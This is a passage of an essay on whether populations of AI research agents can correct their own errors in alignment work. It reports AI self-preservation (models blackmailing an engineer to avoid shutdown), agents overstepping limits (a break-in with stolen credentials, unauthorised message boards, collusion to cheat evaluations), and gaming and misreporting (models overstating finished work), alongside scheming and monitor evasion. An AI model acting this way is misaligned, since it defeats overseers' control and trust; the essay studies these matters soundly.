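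A developer checking its own data knows which model wrote it, but may not have a version of that model without the fault. The test was also easier than a real audit, because each dataset came entirely from a biased teacher and carried only one bias.

These results matter if a developer trains its next model on the records of a research population. Deleting every instance of cheating first may not be enough. Jürß and Liò cite an experiment by Chinmayi Dixit in which training on records of agents at work made a model's behaviour worse, even when every harmful action had been removed beforehand.

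### The fear of model collapse

In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that when each generation of models learns from the previous generation's output, rare content disappears and the output becomes less and less varied, an effect known as model collapse. Bisht and colleagues still cite it as a reason to worry about AI-written papers entering the training data of future AI scientists.

Whether collapse happens depends largely on whether developers keep the old data. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues found, also in 2024, that models deteriorated when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to the original human data.

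Suppose, for example, that each generation estimates an average from 100 measurements, and the next generation draws its own 100 measurements from a model built on that estimate. If every generation discards the earlier measurements, the expected squared error after ten generations is ten times what it was after the first. If every generation keeps all the measurements so far, the error after ten generations is 1.55 times what it was after the first, and it never exceeds 1.65 times.

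Developers have no reason to throw away their human-written text, so total collapse now looks avoidable. But the errors in this example are random, and keeping that text would not remove a false claim that each generation repeats in the same form.

### How reliably does retraining fix a fault?

Retraining is the only kind of turnover that can remove an error from the weights. Its reliability depends on whether good behavior learned in some situations carries over to others.

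In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fault that Anthropic had found in its Claude 4 models. In fictional dilemmas, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers think the main cause was that almost all of the safety training had consisted of ordinary chats, while the dilemmas required the model to act on its own with tools.

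They retrained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of example and measured how often it misbehaved in the three kinds of dilemma:

| Training examples | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Good conduct in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the answers | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | 1% |
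| Advice to users who face a dilemma of their own | 3 million | 1% |

Training a model on thousands of examples of correct behaviour in nearly identical situations had surprisingly little effect. Examples that also explained the behaviour worked much better. A set of examples in which the model only gave people advice, and never had to act itself, worked as well as the largest set while using one twenty-eighth as much text.

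More importantly, training on dilemmas similar to these tests did not make the model better behaved in general, according to an automated audit covering many other situations. The model trained on advice did best in the audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas.

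A narrow correction can therefore be worse than none, because it makes a test useless without removing the fault the test revealed. Suppose the instances in the imagined project found that the new model breaks rules in the simulated office. The developer could train it on thousands of simulated offices until the violations stopped. If the model can tell these offices from real ones, its conduct in real offices might not change, and the next four hundred instances would find nothing wrong.

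Broader material may help to prevent this. Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of them written with these dilemmas in mind. Training on a large collection of this material reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The improvement lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but the tasks in that round also rewarded harmless behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat on tasks that reward cheating.

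These successes may not be typical. Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Corrections may also be getting harder to check. Researchers often read a model's written reasoning to find out why it behaved well or badly, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

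Corrections can also have side effects. All ten methods reported in Chen and colleagues' August study made the models worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 percentage points in five cases. These methods passed the study's check for lost abilities because it used only 200 prompts, too few to distinguish a drop of that size from chance. Methods that improved the score on only one safety test did not carry over to others, consistent with Kutasov and colleagues' findings.

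One experiment in the same study shows how quickly a population might retrain its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 received an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data, and Chen and colleagues rejected any set that made one of ten faults significantly worse. The best set had only about 2,400 examples and raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

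Sonnet 5 was trying to raise that particular audit score, so the 65% may overstate how well the model behaves elsewhere. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether such improvements survive long training on other tasks, which new models usually go through. A human field needs decades to replace its members, so a 60-hour correction would be a large gain if it lasted and applied beyond the audit.

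### Learning from teachers and from rivals

A doctoral student learns a lot from one supervisor, including some of the supervisor's mistakes. But the student also reads papers by people who think the supervisor is wrong, meets them at conferences and may go to work for one of them. By the time the student runs a laboratory, its methods come from several sources, some of which contradict each other.

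A language model first learns from far more varied text than any student reads, including both sides of most published disputes. But its working habits depend heavily on post-training, where a single developer chooses the tasks and graders, and an earlier model may write the examples. Claude drafted the advice that Kutasov and colleagues used as training examples, then reviewed it and rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's constitution. When they left out the final rewriting, the retrained model misbehaved in 19% of dilemmas instead of 1%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore depended on the earlier model's judgement, and if that judgement was flawed, the new model could have learned the flaw from the same examples.

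A developer could bring in rivals by having outside researchers, or another company's model, write or criticise some of the examples. Draganov and colleagues' results suggest that another company's model would pass on biases of its own. But successors with different teachers would be less likely to share biases, and each could detect some of the others' faults.

This would require the developer to train several successors and keep them all in use, instead of replacing everything with the best one. If a useful correction needs only a few thousand examples, extra versions might be affordable. They would still share everything they learned before post-training, like students of different supervisors who had all read the same books.

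## What changes when one developer trains and runs all the researchers?

A developer that trains several new models with different teachers still chooses all the teachers, what the models study, and who reads their findings. Nobody has that much control over human science, so researchers rejected by one institution can often continue at another. In 1995 the University of Pennsylvania demoted the biochemist Katalin Karikó, whose research on messenger RNA had failed to attract grants. Karikó continued the work with a colleague, Drew Weissman, and later at the German company BioNTech, which used the technique in a Covid-19 vaccine.

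### What one developer decides

In the imagined project, one company settles matters that human science leaves to many separate people and organisations:

| What the developer sets | Who settles it in human science | How a mistake could affect the project |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Many teachers, textbooks and journals | All 400 instances trust the same flawed method |
| Rewards | Employers, journals and prize committees | Every instance writes reports that suit the same graders |
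| Stated values | Professions, universities and individual scientists | Every instance weighs caution against usefulness in the same way |
| Research agenda | Governments, companies, charities and scientists | No instance studies records of real use |
| Access to records | Separate laboratories and archives | Critics never see the transcripts that contradict a report |
| Release of results | Authors and thousands of journals | Outsiders read mostly favourable reports |

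Selective release can mislead outsiders even if every instance is honest. Suppose 30 of the 90 reports describe a problem with the new model and 60 do not. If the developer releases all 60 favourable reports and 10 of the others, 14% of the released reports will describe a problem, compared with 33% of the full set.

A sound warning is less likely to be missed when separate institutions judge it. Suppose each of five journals has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting a sound warning. If they decide independently, the chance that all five reject it is about 0.03%, compared with 20% for a single journal. But having five journals also makes a false warning more likely to be published. If each journal has a 20% chance of accepting it, the chance that at least one does is 67%, and other scientists then have to refute it. That trade-off may be reasonable when the warning concerns a model that is about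 to go on sale.

A developer also writes much of the standard by which it judges its models. OpenAI explains in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that its Preparedness Framework sets out the company's own approach to the most serious risks, including where its practices go beyond the law. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, company leaders such as the head of safety systems and the general counsel can propose changes, while outside experts test safeguards and advise. Lawmakers also set some limits, and under European Union rules OpenAI has committed to consider at least every six months whether its safety reports on its most capable models need updating.

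### One decision reaches every instance

Central control can make repairs very fast. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra*, the company says it used the pause to better isolate its training systems, expand monitoring and raise its alignment standards. It held back some larger runs for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August.

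OpenAI compared its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra set off about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour as Sol. The same company trained the model, built the test and reported the score. The fall could mean that Astra behaves better, or that the monitor misses more of its misbehaviour.

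When one developer runs all the researchers, its mistakes can affect all of them. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents install software from the same internal server. The server did not keep its users apart, so agents that OpenAI meant to isolate could leave messages for one another there. Several OpenAI researchers told Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. If separate organisations had run the agents on separate systems, the agents could not all have communicated through one server.

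### Do models favour their own developer?

A developer has a commercial interest in finding its models safe, and training could unintentionally bias its AI researchers toward that conclusion. It would be enough for the company's graders to find reassuring reports slightly more convincing than worrying ones.

Researchers have found favouritism of this kind, but it depends on how they test for it. In 2025, Steven Lehr and colleagues gave several widely used models word-association tasks. The models strongly tended to match positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than those of competitors. The preference vanished when the researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces, apparently because the models often did not recognise which model they were. Models told they were a rival's model favoured the rival. The models showed similar preferences when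 they assessed job candidates and proposals for security software.

The instances in the imagined project would probably run through a programming interface too, but their instructions or the shared record might name their developer. Even if an operator removed the name, an instance could still prefer the developer's usual methods without knowing who made it.

A model can also favour its developer's opinions. In July 2025, outside users noticed that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, sometimes searched for Musk's views before answering questions on disputed subjects. xAI explained that the model had been looking for what the company or Musk might have said. Because xAI controlled every copy, it could correct the fault quickly by changing the instructions for all of them.

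In research, as with self-preference, a high rating may be deserved. A fair test would show a model the same safety report twice, changing only the name of the company whose product it describes. If the model's verdict changes with the name, the quality of the evidence can't be the reason.

### Another developer's model as a checker

A company has less reason to protect a rival's products than its own. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran internal alignment tests on the other's public models. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help simulated users do harm, but that OpenAI's o3 behaved as well as Claude models or better overall. OpenAI found that Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in a test of whether models make up facts, and that they resisted some jailbreaks less well than o3 did.

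The exchange put each company's models through tests the company had not designed. It is harder to tell whether these tests revealed anything the developers had missed, since a company may know about a weakness and not publish it.

Models from different developers still share many errors, so a rival's model is not automatically an independent checker. Ghanem lists six things that a builder and a checker can have in common. Choosing another vendor changes the training procedure and perhaps the model's ancestry, but the two models have usually learned from much of the same public text, and they may use the same software tools. Ghanem proposes measuring independence with a ratio:

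R = (share of the builder's own flaws that the checker misses) / (share of independently planted flaws that it misses)

A ratio of 1 means the checker finds the builder's flaws as well as it finds anyone else's. Suppose one model misses 30% of planted flaws but 60% of the flaws in the builder's reports, so its ratio is 2. Another misses 40% of both, so its ratio is 1. A developer that tested them only on planted flaws would choose the first, although the second would miss a third fewer of the builder's flaws. Calculating the ratio requires a sample of the builder's flaws, which people could collect through random audits.

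Independence also depends on what the checker is asked to check. If the developer gives a rival's model the transcripts from the simulated office and asks how often the new model broke rules, the rival's model may count the violations correctly without considering whether the new model recognised the simulation. Ghanem therefore has people decide what a system ought to do. Törnberg recommends drawing reviewers from different operators, which would help more if the reviewers could also choose some of the questions.

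### An investigation on the developer's terms

The Hugging Face break-in led to an unusually detailed outside investigation by Wijk and Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. For the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. For the third, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search for agents that had used the main message board.

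They changed their minds about some important points. At first they thought that "PHASEONE", a term the agents often used, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit they learned that it was a name, usually of an agent that had organised hundreds of others. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they might not have corrected that mistake.

OpenAI also chose the dates and excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, how well its safeguards worked and whether its planned repairs would be effective. Shortly before the first visit, METR had argued that independent investigators should look at such causes, though it acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

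OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, but OpenAI limited the public version to thirty. It also removed some details of how the main model was trained. Wijk and colleagues say that nothing removed was important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

The investigators took no payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that METR needs good relations with AI companies, and that they worried a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future. These concerns affected some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions.

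About 95% of the agents ran an unreleased OpenAI model that the investigators could not question, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators therefore relied on transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and had to delegate most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that the other 5% of the agents ran.

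Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description. Sol's summary did not make the deception clear. A second Sol instance then suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that Sol was lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Researchers would need to have another company's model read the same transcripts to find out whether Sol's leniency came from its shared training with the agents.

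Outsiders still learned a good deal from the investigation. SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations* reports that the investigation revealed details of how the agents communicated that OpenAI had not already presented. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, complained that OpenAI's own report left the most important questions mostly unanswered, and found the outside report far more revealing. But OpenAI drew on the outside investigation for its report and may have known more than it published, so comparing the two reports can't show what the company would have missed on its own.

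A forum commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* criticised OpenAI for demanding such restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial freedom as the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates plane crashes, and suggested that lawmakers might have to require this after serious incidents.

### The model OpenAI shelved

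In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into its products in October. The model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that it was less honest than its predecessor with users about what it had and hadn't done, and more likely to push ahead without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

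OpenAI confirmed the decision after the newspaper reported it, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). By then, the company had tightened its internal checks. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block even the company's own staff from using a model.

The cancellation is good evidence that people inside a developer can find a fault in a valuable product and persuade the company to act on it. It is weaker evidence that the tests catch most faults, because a model whose faults the tests miss is released as usual. Human researchers raised the concerns, so the case also provides little evidence about whether a population of AI instances would have raised them. The model was worse than its predecessor, so the stronger alignment training OpenAI introduced after July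 had not prevented a new decline.

### Three dismissals

Days later, OpenAI was in a dispute over how it treats the people who do such work. It had dismissed three of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI.

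OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Forlini there had been a pattern of misconduct, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the break-in. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI has not made its specific reasons public.

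The three gave a different account in a joint letter and separate posts. Korbak reported being told, though not in writing, that the reason for the dismissal was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. Wang reported being accused of reading an executive's email. According to Wang, the company had granted access to the email for recruiting, and its IT staff had not acted on a request to remove that access. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In the letter, they say Balesni removed sensitive details from material before sharing it, and they deny leaking concerns about Astra to the press. They also fear OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending METR's work there or reducing outside evaluators' access.

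Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the evidence behind the dismissals. A company that handles dangerous technology needs rules about confidential information, and its staff can break those rules for good or bad reasons. METR had published its findings in August, so the dismissals did not suppress them. The letter expresses a fear about METR's future access but does not report that METR has lost access.

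The case shows that outside evaluators depend on employees whom the developer can dismiss. Even if OpenAI was right, other employees may now be more cautious with evaluators, especially if they don't know exactly what their colleagues did wrong. Clear written rules on what staff may share would reduce that caution without requiring the company to reveal its secrets.

The three researchers could at least tell the public their side and look for work at another company or a university. An AI instance that reaches an unwelcome conclusion has no such options. Its developer can end it, withhold its report and train the next version differently. Letting instances contact outsiders whenever they chose would be dangerous, as the break-in showed. In the imagined project, though, an outside body could automatically receive every report and the transcripts behind it, so a warning would reach outsiders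 without any instance or employee having to defy the developer.

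## Does self-correction work when the research is about alignment?

An outside body that received every report would still have to work out which were right. A computer can settle some questions in alignment research within hours, but experts still disagree about others after years of argument.

### From crisp to fuzzy

In his essay series *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, Leike calls the two ends of this range crisp and fuzzy, terms that Bowkis and colleagues adopt. Crisp tasks have clear tests of success and answers that experts reliably agree on, while fuzzy tasks depend on judgement, and reasonable experts may disagree about them.

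Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to check. It is hard to write down a rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus, but anyone can look and see. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically wrong, because more reviewers would then make the same mistake. Alignment research includes tasks from the whole range:

| Task | What can show that an answer is wrong |
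|---|---|
| Prove that a program has a stated property | A proof checker |
| Train a model to score better on tests of deception | A hidden test |
| Explain why a training method reduced cheating | New experiments that test the explanation's predictions |
| Decide whether conduct in a simulated office predicts conduct in a real one | Records of real use, if people notice the faults |
| Estimate from all the evidence how likely a new model is to be misaligned | Mostly argument, until the model is in use |

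Tasks lower in the table depend more on the researchers' own judgement, so a shared blind spot can do more harm.

Even crisp tasks contain small decisions that nobody checks. An agent that writes code to test a model chooses which behaviours to look for, how to build the setting and how to interpret the results. Bowkis and colleagues describe an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A human researcher probably wouldn't do this, so a human reviewer may not look for it. If all four hundred instances in the imagined project used such a name, the new model could recognise every simulated office as a test.

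### What a proof checker tests

A proof checker is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. It doesn't matter how many agents believe the proof or how they were trained. The ten thousand agents that worked on OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may have shared many blind spots, but the checker would still have rejected any invalid step.

However, the checker tests only the statement it receives. OpenAI's theorem is that the equations can break down when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A reader who missed that condition would think the agents had proved the same for a fluid with no outside force, which is a different problem.

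The gap between a formal statement and its purpose could matter more in safety work. Suppose a developer wants to be sure that isolated agents can't communicate, and its model instances prove that no agent can send another a direct message over the network. The proof could be correct and still not cover the route that OpenAI's agents used in July 2026, a shared software server. Someone has to compare the statement with its purpose, and copies of the model that wrote it may overlook the same route.

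Proof also covers only a small part of alignment research. Researchers can state precisely what it means for a program to isolate two machines from each other, but nobody has an equally precise definition of honesty that a checker could apply to a large language model.

### What a hidden test adds

Hidden tests provide some of the checking for experiments that proof checkers provide for proofs. For each fault in Anthropic's August 2026 study of automated alignment researchers, Chen and colleagues hid one test from the agents and used the operating system to block access to its data.

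The agents tried to improve scores on visible tests, which differed from the hidden test in their scenarios, source of questions or format. For example, the agents trained a model to ignore malicious instructions embedded in text, and the hidden test checked whether it also ignored them while using software tools. Gains carried over to the hidden test only when the agents had worked on several visible tests.

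Even if every copy in a team believes in a bad method, a hidden test can still give it a low score. The test protects less well if the copies already know it. Most of the hidden tests in this study came from published benchmarks, so the agents might have read about them in training, although nobody told them which ones Chen and colleagues would use.

A hidden test also becomes less independent each time researchers use it to choose between methods. Chen and colleagues used hidden test scores to choose among the leading methods, so they judged the winners with a separate audit. They warn that all these tests are only stand-ins for behaviour in real use, and that agents have no score to improve when a fault is too new or rare to have a test.

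### Why a safety estimate is hard to check

Before releasing a model, a developer has to combine such results into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the model is to be misaligned. Bowkis and colleagues focus on one form of misalignment, scheming, in which a model covertly pursues a hidden objective. They imagine a chain of models in which each one helps assess the next, then hands over the work if its successor passes.

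They are concerned about a convincing assessment that is wrong. They assume that the first model in the chain is not scheming, so nobody is sabotaging the research. They also set aside cases in which the researchers find no way to align the next model, because the developer would then know it had failed.

Their argument starts from the fact that a developer most wants to know whether a new model would cause a disaster if it had the power to, but can't safely test this directly. Researchers instead run honesty tests, examine signals inside the model, or study weaker models with deliberately planted faults. They then have to judge how much the results reveal about the new model.

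Other sciences also use stand-ins. Testing a drug on patients would give a more direct answer, but it could kill them, so researchers test it on cells in a dish. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, argues that this trade-off may be worse in alignment than in research on making AI more capable. A company training an AI to trade shares can begin with pretend money and move on to real money. A bad result may be expensive, but the company can learn from it and try again.

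The argument is much stronger for rare, serious failures than for common, mild ones. Daily users of a released model will notice if it often lies about finishing its work. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misconduct by current models is often easy to catch because the models describe their intentions in their written reasoning or do something obviously deceptive. Everyday use reveals much less about a fault that appears only when a model has the chance to do serious damage.

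### Mistakes that pass review

The next part of the argument is that training on human approval leaves behind the mistakes that reviewers miss. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes models that exaggerate what they have achieved, play down problems and claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. It draws on one person's experience and doesn't measure how often this happens. It supports the idea that models learn to make work look good, but it only covers mistakes that someone noticed, so it doesn't show how many go unnoticed.

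Human scientists also write to persuade reviewers. In many kinds of work, though, something that only looks right eventually fails visibly, as when a program crashes or a sales plan brings in no customers. A misleading safety report may cause no visible trouble until it is too late to correct.

The problem could grow as agents take over more of the work. People invented "performance gap recovered", the score that Anthropic's agents tried to raise in April 2026. If agents invent the next such score and it has a subtle flaw, every study that tries to raise the score will inherit the flaw. Agents may also come to rely on arguments that no person can follow.

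Bowkis and colleagues discuss two possible remedies. One is to train models on a related task that people can grade, such as predicting the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that this teaches them to design good new ones. But if the existing tests are poor, learning to predict their results doesn't teach a model much about honesty.

The other remedy is scalable oversight, which means helping people judge work they could not judge alone. For example, AI systems can break a large question into smaller ones or debate it in front of a human judge. Some of the smaller questions will still be hard, such as how far results from a deliberately faulty model apply to an ordinary one. The method can still work if people answer the smaller questions more reliably than the large one. Someone must then combine the answers, which is difficult if they depend on one another.

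### Ten studies that share an assumption

Individual studies can each be sound and still lead to a false conclusion when combined. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that all provide evidence against scheming but rely on the same theory of how models behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten lose their value as evidence.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new model is misaligned, and ten studies then find nothing wrong with it. Each result is three times as likely if the model is aligned as if it is misaligned (a likelihood ratio of 3). If the studies are independent, each one divides the odds of misalignment by three. The odds fall from 1 to 4 to about 1 to 236,000, or a 0.0004% chance.

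Now suppose all ten studies share a framework that has a 20% chance of being wrong, in which case misaligned models pass as easily as aligned ones. After n reassuring studies, the odds of misalignment are

odds = (0.2 / 0.8) × (0.2 + 0.8 / 3ⁿ)

Adding studies makes the last term smaller but doesn't change the 0.2 before it:

| Reassuring studies | Chance of misalignment if the studies are independent | Chance if they share the framework |
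|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 7.7% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 5.4% |
| 10 | 0.0004% | 4.8% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 4.8% |

With ten studies, a developer that wrongly assumes the studies are independent underestimates the risk by a factor of more than ten thousand. Ninety more studies of the same kind would barely reduce the actual risk, but one more reassuring study that did not rely on the framework would reduce it from 4.8% to 1.6%. If the developer had split the ten studies evenly between two frameworks, each with an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the risk would be about 1%.

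*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) similarly argues that using several safety techniques together gives much more protection if they fail under different conditions. Every technique can fail under some conditions. Methods that monitor a model's internal activity, for example, may fail if dangerous behaviour does not correspond to a stable pattern there.

Sceptical readers might trust AI-written studies less, in which case unreliable research would mainly waste effort, because much of it would hardly change anyone's mind. But they would have to discount the studies as a group, which requires knowing what the studies have in common. Discounting each one separately isn't enough. A reader who lowers every likelihood ratio from 3 to 1.5 but still treats the ten studies as independent would estimate the risk at 0.4%, less than a tenth of the true figure.

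Some shared assumptions are easy to find, such as a technique that two papers both use, but others stay hidden even when researchers compare the studies in pairs. Suppose that whenever three tests are run, either exactly one fails or all three do, and the four possible outcomes are equally likely. Each test then fails half the time, and any two fail together a quarter of the time, as independent tests would. But all three also fail together a quarter of the time, which is twice as often as if they were independent. The formula for the effective number of judges uses only correlations between pairs, so its result would be three, as if the tests were independent.

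Dependence can also appear suddenly. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to influence its own training, which would make every study that had assumed this was impossible unreliable at once. Financial analysts had a comparable problem before the 2008 crisis. They estimated how often mortgages would default together using data from a period of rising house prices, and their estimates fitted that period well but were badly wrong when prices fell.

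These analysts showed that people can make this mistake without AI. Bowkis and colleagues trace shared errors in alignment research to human reviewers and research methods as well as to the agents' common training. A population of AI instances has one advantage over a human community here, because an operator can require every instance to list its assumptions and then count how many reports depend on each. The lists would still omit any assumption that no instance noticed it was making.

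### Acting before the mistake appears

In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the ether. Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiment and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity led them to give up the idea. The error could safely last for decades because no one's safety depended on getting the answer right.

If a safety assessment wrongly passes a misaligned model, the developer puts that model to use, and it may then help assess its successor. If each new model has an independent 4.8% chance of being misaligned despite passing, the chance that at least one of ten models is misaligned is 39%.

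Leike, quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, sees reason for optimism because developers have released many models with fairly small improvements between them, which lets them improve their safeguards gradually too. After the July break-in, OpenAI was still able to pause training and change its methods, which supports his view.

Learning from mistakes this way requires small failures to come before large ones. Developers will soon see plenty of examples if a model behaves badly in one conversation in a thousand, but they may see none if it behaves well until it has a realistic chance of escaping control. The note on automating alignment treats the pace of progress as one of the main points of disagreement, because slower progress makes successive models more similar, and lessons from one are then more likely to apply to the next.

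In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues wrote that developers could reliably test alignment methods only on models weaker than people. Models have since done some research that people had not managed, including the Navier–Stokes proof. Human reviewers may therefore already be losing the ability to reliably follow everything a model does, at least in some fields.

### Can ordinary science check the rest?

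The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who co-wrote Claude's constitution, made a more hopeful case in 2025. He divides research into three kinds by how people evaluate it. Some work only has to improve a number, such as a test score. Some resembles biology or physics, where researchers run experiments, propose explanations and test what those explanations predict. The rest resembles philosophy or long-range forecasting, where people can do little except think and argue.

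Carlsmith groups a lot of alignment research with biology and physics, and thinks people have a good record of judging such work. Alignment researchers have an advantage over many other scientists, such as neuroscientists studying the human brain, because they can copy a model, change any part of it and repeat an experiment as often as they like.

Empirical alignment research could also help people judge the more philosophical kind. Carlsmith suggests planting errors in philosophical arguments to see whether AI-assisted reviewers catch them. Researchers could build toy civilisations, ask an AI to predict their future, and then run them forward to check the predictions. They could also train a model on easy problems, test it on harder ones, and use the result to predict its performance on problems that nobody can grade.

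That last method might not distinguish a model that has learned to give correct answers from one that has learned to give answers that only look correct. Both score well on problems people can grade, and they differ only on problems people can't.

Ordinary science also depends on judgements that experiments alone don't settle. One critic of Carlsmith's argument describes finding two estimates of how long the brain takes to reabsorb certain chemical messengers, one of about 1 millisecond and the other of about 10. Repeating the measurements might only reproduce both numbers. The critic thinks one of them rests on a false assumption about what the experiment measured.

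Carlsmith replies that experiments can test such an explanation once somebody proposes it. This is true, but a population of copies still has to be brought to propose it. A person can usually check an instance's claim that a study has overlooked something, but has no particular claim to check if four hundred instances say that nothing is missing.

Carlsmith also expects help from companies that want AI to do biology or medical research, since they have to solve many of the same evaluation problems. But that help may come too late if AI companies automate their own research first.

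Recent progress is mostly in the areas where Carlsmith's case is strongest. *Alignment is not solved*, a January 2026 essay by Leike, reported that Claude was writing almost all of the code for Anthropic's alignment research and doing most of the transcript reading. It says that fuzzy tasks, such as judging which research is worth doing, might become the bottleneck. Anthropic's two studies of automated alignment researchers also used problems with measurable scores.

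The main disagreement is about the final assessment. Carlsmith compares it to rocket engineering and nuclear safety, where people understand a system well enough to predict how it will behave in conditions in which they can't risk a failure. Bowkis and colleagues think an unnoticed error is likely in the judgement about which results will carry over. Carlsmith accepts that this judgement is partly philosophical, and that a scheming model could corrupt the experiments behind it.

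An experiment could narrow the disagreement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving agents records of research projects that finished after the agents' training cutoff, and comparing the agents' judgements with the known results. To test a population of copies, researchers could choose projects whose early findings looked convincing but later proved wrong. They could then see whether any copy objected and whether the others took the objection seriously.

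### Wrong beliefs and wrong aims

The errors discussed so far have been about facts. The instances may all believe that the new model can't recognise a simulated office, but they would change their minds if someone showed them that it can. If they instead share a flaw in what they want, such as a slight preference for findings that allow their developer to release the new model, no experiment on that model would contradict the preference, and they might not regard it as a mistake.

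Human scientists also have bad motives, but their motives differ. A scientist who wants a company's product to succeed may face a reviewer who wants it to fail, whereas a researcher and reviewer that are copies of the same model want the same outcome.

Some alignment researchers hope that models will help to correct such flaws. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) calls an AI corrigible if it is disposed to keep people informed and in control, and to help them find and fix its faults. He claims that a sufficiently corrigible AI will tend to become more so, because it wants any successor it builds to share its overseers' goals, whereas an ordinary agent would want the successor to share its own goals, including any flaws. Even if a corrigible AI understands its overseers' goals imperfectly, it knows that they would like the next model to understand them better.

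Christiano compares a series of corrigible models to someone walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side does no lasting harm. Without corrigibility, it would be more like walking along a balance beam. If the models are corrigible, the developer only needs to start close enough to the right goals, not specify them perfectly.

Christiano calls this picture a simplification and says the argument is not formal. The argument also does not apply to every helpful AI. If a model accepts correction only because it thinks its goals match its overseers', a small difference between their goals could give it a reason to resist.

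*Corrigibility Transformation*, a machine-learning paper, likewise argues that many partly learned goals give an AI a reason to avoid further changes to them. It proposes a way to turn nearly any goal into a corrigible one without making the AI less effective. The method relies on the AI's predictions of the reward it would get if it could prevent such changes without losing any reward by doing so.

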